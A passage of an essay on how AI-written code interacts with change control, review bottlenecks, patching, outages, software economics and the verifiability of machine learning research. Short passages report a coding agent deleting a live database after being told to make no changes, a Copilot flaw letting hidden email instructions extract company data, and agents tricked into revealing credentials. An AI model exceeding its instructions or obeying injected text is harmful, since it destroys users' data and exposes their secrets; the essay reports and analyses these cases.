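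CrowdStrike did not release its faulty update of July 2024 gradually, which appalled security experts, according to the Spokesman-Review's *CrowdStrike blames global IT outage on bug in checking updates*. Federal News Network's *Effective EDR* (2024) reports that the core of CrowdStrike's program had passed Microsoft certification, but the company issued smaller updates too often to have each one certified.

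Aircraft software faces stricter rules. The standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way to show that software is safe enough. The standard has five levels, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must check the work. Developers must trace the code to written requirements and derive their tests from those requirements.

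At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled a lever and at least one of two sensors detects the ground. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2^n.

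After a change to aircraft software, the developer must work out which requirements, code and tests are affected and repeat the relevant checks. An AI could do much of this work. But if a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C, the standard for such software, requires the developer to show that the tool is reliable. An AI can therefore write aircraft code fairly easily under the standard, as long as the usual checks follow, but replacing the people who do the checking is much harder.

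Certification doesn't guarantee a good specification. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified with a flight-control program that could repeatedly push the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The program largely did what its designers had specified, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Whom the controls slow down

An intruder who steals the bank engineer's password gets the engineer's permissions, with the same limits, but has no reason to wait for a colleague's approval.

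| Control | Effect on the engineer | Effect on an intruder using the engineer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Must work on a copy of the code | Can reach only that copy, unless they find a way to gain more permissions |
| Separation of duties | Must wait for someone else to install the change | Must take over a second account or find a flaw that makes it unnecessary |
| Code review | Must wait for a colleague | None, unless they send their code through the normal process |
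| Staged rollout | Must wait for evidence from real use | None on commands they run directly on a server |
| Certification | Must repeat the required checks | None, unless the equipment refuses unapproved software |

Permissions restrict both authorised users and intruders, while change control slows owners and defenders but not an intruder who ignores it. Obstacles that delay useful deployment therefore may not delay harm, which weakens one reason for expecting AI's effects to arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, but an attacker can use AI against an organisation that has not adopted it.

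The distinction is less clear when a machine enforces the process. If the bank's servers run only programs with the release team's digital signature, an intruder must steal the signing key, find a flaw in the check or get malicious code signed. The SolarWinds attackers got the company to sign their code by inserting it while the company's systems were assembling the program, after its engineers had written and reviewed the source. Strict change control also makes an intruder easier to notice, because an unapproved change stands out.

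Permissions have a different weakness because the software that enforces them can have flaws. The PHP2Shell attackers had only limited rights on the firewalls they entered until they used a second flaw to gain full control. An AI that is good at finding such flaws weakens permissions directly, but it can speed up a bank's approvals only if the bank lets it.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job gives a limited gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

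1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If coding is 30% of the time needed to deliver a change, coding ten times faster makes delivery 1.37 times faster (1 / 0.73). Even instant coding gives only 1.43 times (1 / 0.7). To do better, the organisation has to shorten the other 70%. If it halved that time as well as coding ten times faster, delivery would be 2.6 times faster.

Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes. A company works on many changes at once, so its output depends on the stage with the least capacity. If engineers write 100 changes a week and reviewers can read 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week unless the company finds more reviewers, has them review less carefully or stops requiring human review.

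*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents all three responses at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of them.

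The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% of all pull requests.

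The number of pull requests with such a comment therefore grew only about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). If reviewers had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests without doing more work than they did, the total number could also have grown only about 1.7-fold. Human review was limiting output, and the company got around that limit by requiring less review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, but this measure misses many defects and security flaws. In the tests of AI reviewers described earlier, even the best accepted 45% of wrong patches. The doubling is also in merged code, which is not the same as released products, and it overstates what AI caused, since other things changed over the same months. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output 1.46-fold, though the exact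 figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

### Old systems

The same study found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and banks often run code much older than that.

A *legacy system* is an old system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change. Many banks and governments run programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960. The people who wrote these programs have often retired, and the programs may have few tests. Other software may rely on their undocumented behaviour. Suppose a payroll program rounds half-cents down because of a union agreement from 1983. A programmer who changes the rounding to the standard method breaks the agreement, but the change would pass a test based on the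 general rules of arithmetic.

A bank replacing an old program can test the new one by sending the same transactions to both and comparing the results. But a three-month trial has only a one in four chance of including an event that happens once a year. Moving the data is also risky. When the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. The failure cost the bank about £330 million, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

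Industrial controllers are even harder to replace. They can run for decades, and their owners may have to stop a factory to update them. The French refrigerator attacks succeeded partly because many of the controllers no longer received updates.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for some kinds of modernisation. Amazon said in 2024 that its AI tool had cut the time to upgrade a typical Java program from about 50 developer-days to a few hours, saving the company an estimated 4,500 developer-years. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had reviewed nine million lines of old code and saved 280,000 hours of work. The tool translates code, including COBOL, into plain-English specifications that programmers can use to write a modern version. In February 2026 IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of the world's COBOL, lost about 13% of its market value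 in a day after Anthropic promoted Claude's ability to modernise such code.

The first two figures are companies' estimates of their own savings, and the fall in IBM's shares reflects what investors expected. The Bun port is better evidence of what AI can do, but Bun had more than a million automatic checks and a creator who knew the code well. A bank with a 40-year-old ledger may have neither. AI can write the missing tests by recording what the old program does, but someone still has to decide whether its odd behavior is a mistake or a deliberate rule, such as one required by a union agreement.

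Some obstacles lie outside the code. The FAA is replacing copper telephone lines with fibre-optic ones, which includes converting more than 3,600 routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. L3Harris, the contractor responsible, told lawmakers that it had installed 400 new routers, of which only 69 were operational, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The old routers are about 25 years old and were due for replacement in 2006 (The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026)). A better programmer could help configure the new ones, but a technician still has to visit each site.

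### Why patching is slow

Many companies take weeks or months to install a patch (Alspach, 2026, *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*). Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity chief at the US National Security Agency (NSA), says this is because many systems are outdated or unsupported and many organisations lack the staff (SC Media, *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*).

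Waiting to install a patch can also be sensible. In an invented example, installing a patch at once carries a 1% chance of an outage that would cost a bank $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000. A week of testing cuts the chance of an outage to 0.1%, which reduces the expected loss by $45,000. If the chance of an attack through the flaw during that week is 0.1%, and an attack would cost $10 million, waiting adds an expected loss of $10,000, so the bank should test first. If AI lets attackers build exploits faster and the chance of an attack rises to 1%, waiting adds an expected loss of $100,000, and the bank should install the patch untested, even though it may have more outages than before.

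Owners sometimes shut down their own systems to protect them. When PHP2Shell became public in October 2026, CISA urged organisations to install the fix or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the emergency measures affected banks, airlines, Wikipedia and parts of the BBC.

Another option is to patch only the flaws that matter most. According to Alspach, an executive at the consulting firm Accenture estimates that about 80% of worried clients at first wanted to patch faster, and that about the same share now want to rethink their whole approach. But using severity scores to choose which flaws to patch has become riskier, because AI can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

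### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, four large American organisations had serious outages. All four followed changes that the owners or their contractors had made.

| Organisation | Change before the outage | Known link to flaws found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | A fix for its network gateways, released from July | None |
| FAA, 13 November | A new router in Arkansas | None |
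| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software release that morning, according to an FBI official | Unknown, since the release's purpose is not public |
| NSA, 17 November | Maintenance on an internal network for classified information | Patches for PHP, according to the director of national intelligence |

Senior officials blamed the tech outages on the pace of patching. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI was finding so many flaws that organisations had to patch them at once, often on systems not built for such rapid change. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also linked the outages to patching and upgrades (ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026)). Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former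 White House cybersecurity official, suspected the same cause.

Administration officials gave different accounts. On the day Clayton gave this explanation, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated". PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* also describes the three incidents in its title as unrelated.

The details mostly support Rubio. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in a fix that the company had rolled out in stages over several weeks and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Its load tests had missed the defect because they used older machines with fewer processor cores. On 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat service, onto the affected servers while nearly 14% of them were out of service for another reason. As servers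 failed, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

The defective change was months old, so Microsoft could not quickly remove it with its usual tools for reversing a recent release. A staged rollout tests a change only under the conditions that occur while people are watching, and the conditions that triggered this defect had not occurred during that time. A later report ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*).

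The FAA's outage began with a technician who had tried to install the router on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. According to FedScoop, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages. The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and flights did not resume for nearly five hours (MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

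L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The company said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. In *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the new routers kept working but the old equipment became unstable. None of these accounts involves a security patch.

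JPMorgan's case is less clear. The bank blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises, according to the Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). In Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, an FBI official traced the disruption to a release earlier that day. That release could have been a hurried security patch or an ordinary update.

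Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) points out that only the NSA's outage has an explicit public link to AI. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", while Clayton said on the day of the outage that the work concerned PHP (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026).

Warner's account therefore explains this week poorly, but the mechanism is sound. If one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage, an organisation that installs 1,000 patches a year can expect a serious outage every ten years, and an organisation that installs 10,000 can expect one every year. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, expects clearing the backlog of flaws to take "a couple of years" (Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026)).

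### Whether the limits will last

Outages give owners a reason to tighten change control, even though faster attackers are a reason to loosen it. After the ground stop, the FAA said it would reconsider its usual practice of doing maintenance at remote sites during the day. Matishak reports that the Department of Homeland Security planned to discuss with companies whether they should warn customers before large upgrades.

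In programming, human approval is already becoming less common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI. Of those that were merged, 79% had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Projects also approved AI-assisted work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from people with little responsibility for the code than when it came from core members, the opposite of the pattern for work done without AI.

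*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI-written pull requests than for others. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", which suggests people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

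People also approve fewer of an agent's individual steps as they get used to it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, so some had switched from approving steps in advance to supervising the work. Supervision works for mistakes that a person can notice and undo in time.

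An agent can disobey an instruction if its permissions allow the action. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent could do this because its account had access to the live data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from live ones, an ordinary use of least privilege.

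Giving agents wide permissions can also help intruders. Joyce warned that companies were connecting agents to email and internal documents, and that hackers who got inside had used a company's own agents to find material for extortion. An outsider may not need an account. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

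It is uncertain how common such problems are. In a 2025 SailPoint survey, 80% of companies said their AI agents had done something unintended, and 23% said someone had tricked an agent into revealing passwords or other credentials. SailPoint sells software for managing access, so it has a commercial interest in the results, and "unintended" can cover minor mistakes.

Certification will probably last longer than code review, because an aircraft maker can't drop it without a regulator's consent, while a software company can replace its reviewers whenever it likes. If a bank let one agent write, approve and install changes to its ledger, it would remove the delays that Amdahl's law describes. But an intruder would then need to take over only one account instead of two or three.

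## Who gains when code becomes cheap

Cheap code benefits whoever supplies the other things a software product needs, and those suppliers may be neither programmers nor AI companies. This affects premise R3 in lawful use, where people buy programming openly instead of using it to break into computer systems. If anyone can buy excellent programming for a few dollars, skill at it gives little control over other people.

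### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are *substitutes* if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and *complements* if it increases that demand. An AI that writes routine code is a substitute for programmers who do only that, but a complement to people who decide whether code is safe to install, because there is now more code to judge. Many programmers do both jobs, so their pay could rise or fall.

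When one input gets cheaper, more firms can afford to make the product, and they all need the other inputs. If the supply of those inputs can't grow quickly, the firms bid up the price.

Suppose a company sells an appointment program to 1,000 dentists, each of whom would pay up to $1,500 for it. Writing the program costs $900,000, and finding and signing up each dentist costs $400. AI then cuts the cost of writing the program by 90%.

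| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Signing up 1,000 dentists | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total cost | $1,300,000 | $490,000 |
| Price per dentist that covers the cost | $1,300 | $490 |
| Most the company could pay to sign up each dentist | $600 | $1,410 |

The total cost falls by only 62%, because signing up dentists costs as much as before. If rivals can write a similar program for $90,000 and reach dentists as easily, competition pushes the price towards $490 and the dentists get the saving. But if the only good way to reach dentists is through one trade association's newsletter, rivals will bid against each other for space in it, and the association could take the whole $810,000 saving without writing any code. The original company keeps the saving only if it has something its rivals lack, such as long contracts with the dentists.

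### Code written and software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of a gain in coding reaches finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

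AI that completes lines of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Agents working alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents working alone brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at stages closer to users.

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
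| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 30% rise in releases may understate what users gained, because releases vary in size and developers wrote about 13 times as many lines of code for each one as before (17.3/1.3). But AI may simply write longer code.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people were using more software. The number of new apps rose a lot in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. Either the extra apps were poor, which would make knowing what to build the scarce input, or people hadn't discovered them, which would make access to customers the scarce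 input. The data can't separate the two explanations.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A program that saves twelve accountants an hour a day would never appear in an app store, so the flat usage figures don't show that cheap code has had little value.

From the way the gains shrink, the researchers estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and values above one mean that they replace each other easily. For a single stage that gives the two equal weight, the standard formula for output is

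(0.5·A^(−3) + 0.5·H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where A is AI's output, H is human effort, both start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26%, a ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law.

In the same formula, if each input earns what its last unit adds, doubling A cuts AI's share of the income from 50% to 11% and more than doubles the total paid for human effort. Programmers receive that money only if they do the scarce work. The equal weights used here are only an illustration.

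### When checking costs more than doing

Checking is one candidate for the scarce work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theoretical model around two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify it, in their model, is the cost of having a person establish that the result is right. This falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long the results take to appear. The two costs divide work into four zones, shown below with invented examples.

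| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | *Safe industrial zone*: converting dates to a new format | *Runaway risk zone*: running a company's purchasing for a year |
| Hard to automate | *Human artisan zone*: repairing an old clock | *Pure tacit zone*: winning the trust of a rival firm's chief executive |

As AI improves, more tasks become cheap to do, but some of them remain too expensive to check. In the model, the amount of AI work that people can check therefore limits how much real value the economy gets from AI, however much it produces.

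Firms may use AI work unchecked even when a check is worth its cost. Suppose an AI-written contract has a 9% chance of containing an error that costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $180. A lawyer would charge $100 to find and fix the error. A firm that bears the whole loss should pay the lawyer. If its customers bear 60% of the loss, the firm's expected loss is only $72, so it saves money by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues call this harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they want liability rules that make firms pay for it.

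One prediction is that profits will move to firms that can vouch for AI's work and pay when it is wrong. Catalini calls this "liability as a service", according to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. For example, a payroll supplier that promised to pay any tax penalty its program caused could charge more than a rival that sold identical code without that promise. The prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how much buyers will pay for such promises.

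The model's most doubtful assumption is that checking will stay expensive. A proof checker or a thorough test suite can replace many hours of human reading, and AI can help with the rest. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots. The experiment with Claude reviewers supports this warning, since even the best one accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. But its reviews were very cheap, so AI can lower the cost of checking code to a modest standard even if it can't reach a high one.

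The supply of human checkers could also shrink, because people learn to judge work partly by doing the junior jobs that AI is taking over. Murray reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, though such a fall can have other causes.

### Where the money has gone

Companies that use AI have not reported a general rise in profits. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The share who said AI had affected their organisation's earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Over the same year, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

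These are respondents' own estimates, and only 10% of them said their organisations were expanding agents in software engineering, so the survey is weak evidence about cheap code in particular. Flat profits also don't mean nobody gained. If all of a company's competitors have the same tools, the savings may go to its customers, like the dentists who pay $490.

Investors expected software companies to lose. In early 2026, those in the S&P 500 lost about $830 billion in market value in roughly a week, after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Their revenues had not fallen. Salesforce's grew by about 10% in the year to January 2026, and ServiceNow's by more than 20% in 2025. But business customers often sign contracts for several years, so losing customers would reduce revenue only slowly. Later falls in share prices are harder to interpret. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's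 IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes a sell-off in October to doubts about whether spending on data centres and chips would pay off, which is nearly the opposite worry.

AI companies' revenues have grown very quickly. Anthropic first published detailed accounts in October 2026, in a filing made before it sold shares to the public. US rules require an audit of the full-year figures in such a filing but not of part-year figures. The table combines numbers from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

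| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating loss | Audit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Yes |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | No |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | No |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but did not repeat it in the third. Its much larger net losses come mainly from an accounting charge that grew with the company's value. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives a *run rate* of $81 billion at the end of October, an unaudited figure that projects recent revenue over a full year. OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, has published no comparable accounts.

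Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue. It has also committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for the same purpose, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that costs are a constraint for customers too, with operating costs limiting AI use at several companies in McKinsey's survey.

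Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it for users to reach its customers. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon and Google also rent it computing power and together own 28.4% of its shares, so they can profit from cheap code even if customers prefer Claude to their own models.

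There is less evidence on private data. Catalini and colleagues expect reliable records of what worked and what failed to become more valuable, because a rival can't produce them just by writing code. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. The two companies were already training a model together, and records of which suggestions programmers accept would help train it. But Fortune (2026) describes the goal as getting a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so the price doesn't show what the records were worth.

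### How the savings on one project might divide

The Bun port roughly shows how an AI company and its customers split the gain from cheap code. The AI cost about $165,000 and replaced an estimated year's work by three engineers. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, an outside customer would have saved $735,000, or 82% of the $900,000 the engineers would have cost. Anthropic would have received $165,000 and spent about $91,000 of it on computing, based on its average for the first half of 2026.

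Bun belongs to Anthropic, so no outside customer made this saving. Few projects are as easy to check. How much of the saving a customer keeps also depends on competition between AI companies. A company with the only model that could do the job could have charged nearly $900,000. Superhuman skill at programming makes a company rich only if the company can withhold it and customers can't get something nearly as good elsewhere.

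### Control without much revenue

A firm can earn little and still control something that many others depend on. Anthropic's share structure separates earnings from control. Its seven founders hold a special share through a company, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. Amazon's stake, worth about $159 billion at the offer price, carries no votes. The founders have other shares that make them rich, but their control doesn't depend on the value of those shares.

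Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face shows how much a buyer will pay for a position in a market. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, according to Nvidia. Fortune (2026) points out that the price is about 86 times the site's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia values the site's central place in open-source AI more than its current business. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth only about 19 times its annualised revenue. Morningstar's *Nvidia* considers the deal strategically useful but too small to affect Nvidia's financial results.

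Nvidia already sells the most AI chips. If it owned Hugging Face, it could make models that run best on its chips easier to find. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, promised that the site would stay open to everyone and that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia's technology. Nvidia has some business reason to keep that promise. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argues that the site keeps its developers by staying neutral between chip makers. If Nvidia favoured its own products too openly, developers could move their models elsewhere, which would make the site much less valuable.

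US competition officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so any power it would gain is still hypothetical.

### The dispute over Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies. On 28 August 2026, shortly after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply any new ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because other companies run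 by Elon Musk had broken them.

OpenAI also sells Codex, a rival to Cursor, so the decision could have helped its own product. The market-research firm IDC, in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had turned access to models into a competitive tool. Whatever OpenAI's motive, SpaceX had paid $60 billion for a product that another company could make less useful by withdrawing its models. The damage would have been limited, since Cursor offered other models and IDC noted that programmers could still connect to OpenAI's through their own accounts.

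OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained access to the newer GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

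Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI gained from its threat. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular tool before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought. If those guesses are right, each company needed the other, and OpenAI had less power than its contract suggests because it would have lost money by refusing to sell.

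### Many small producers or a few owners

Some people expect cheap code to spread ability widely. Catalini and colleagues write that AI could let one person work at the scale of a traditional start-up. A florist who could not afford a $50,000 ordering system might describe one to an AI and have it by the evening. Others expect control to concentrate in the companies that own the models, chips and platforms, because the florist would depend on an AI company to maintain the system and on an app store or search engine to bring in customers.

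Demirer and colleagues found larger gains in coding activity among developers who had been less active. This favours the first forecast, as does the rise in new apps. But usage of those apps has stayed flat, which favours the second forecast, because more people are producing software without reaching more users. McKinsey found that only 22% of respondents from smaller organisations were expanding their use of agents, the same share as a year earlier, which also favours the second forecast. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, warn that uneven adoption could widen gaps in skill and income.

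AI companies' profits could help show who gains. If customers can easily switch between models, competition should keep prices close to costs, and most of the gain should go to users. Anthropic's small operating losses are consistent with this, but also with spending heavily now to dominate later. Rising profits and customers who stay after a price increase would be much better evidence of concentration. Chip makers and cloud companies could still make large profits while the AI companies compete with each other.

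None of this money goes to the AI system that writes the code. It can't own shares or sign contracts, and its developer can replace it with a newer model. A system could gain influence if a company let it decide what to build, which suppliers to use and how to spend the computing budget. That influence would come from those permissions, which the company could take back as long as it still had people, or another system, able to do the work.

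## How verifiable machine learning research is compared with coding

AI companies can use easily produced code in their own research on better models. A machine can check some of that research about as easily as ordinary code. But a researcher also needs to know whether a change improves a model, whether the improvement will hold in a much larger one, and whether the question was worth asking. Those checks are slower and noisier, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for the value of a question. Premise R1 of the reply from software, which counts AI research among the fields checkable enough to train on, therefore holds better for some stages of research than for others.

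### The stages of a research project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model learns more if its training texts are ordered from easy to hard instead of randomly. They have to choose this question over others, design a comparison, write the code, run it, decide whether any difference is real, and judge whether it would hold for a model a thousand times larger. The table compares each stage with an ordinary coding task that comes with tests.

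| Work | Cost of a check | Delay | Noise | How well the check matches what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | Very low | Seconds or minutes | Low | Fairly well, though tests pass some wrong code |
| Choosing the question | Hard to state, since it depends on other people's later work | Years | Very high | Poorly |
| Designing the experiment | One or more training runs | Hours to weeks | High | Partly, since a bad design also produces a result |
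| Writing the code | Low | Seconds or minutes | Low | Less well than in ordinary coding |
| Running it | Little beyond the run itself | Minutes to weeks | Low | Well, since the run either finishes or crashes |
| Reading the result | Repeated training runs | Days or weeks | High | Partly, since a score can improve by luck |
| Judging whether it holds at scale | A large training run | Weeks or months | Hard to measure, since few can afford to repeat the run | Very well |

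Research code is harder to check than it looks. Suppose an experiment tests whether the order of a model's training texts affects its performance, but a bug leaves the texts in random order. The program still runs normally, and the results seem to show that order makes no difference. The researcher has no correct score to compare them with (the oracle problem again), so they may abandon a good idea because of the bug.

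### Expensive checks and missing ones

Tasks can be hard to verify for quite different reasons, though people often divide them only into easy to verify and hard to verify.

| Obstacle | Example in AI research | Whether more money or computing power helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Training a large model to test one change | Yes |
| Noise | Two identical training recipes give different scores | Yes, by paying for more runs |
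| Delay | Finding out whether a line of research leads anywhere | Only a little |
| Imperfect proxy | A benchmark score rises but the model is no more useful | Partly, by paying for more varied benchmarks |
| Disagreement | Experts differ on whether a paper is any good | Partly, by paying more experts |
| Danger | Testing whether a very powerful system would turn on people | No |

A company with enough chips can overcome cost and noise, and so turn some hard-to-check research into research it can train on. Disagreement is more stubborn. In 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. A rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

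The danger of testing mostly affects research on *alignment*, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that benchmark results eventually show whether an idea for making models more capable works. The most direct test of whether a superhuman system is safe would be to release it, but a failure could be catastrophic, so researchers have to rely on safer, less direct evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-produced alignment research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

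### What a better score establishes

Researchers usually check a change to training by measuring the *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A benchmark score measures success on a particular set of questions. Both are real verifiers, but a better number from a single run is weak evidence that the change helped.

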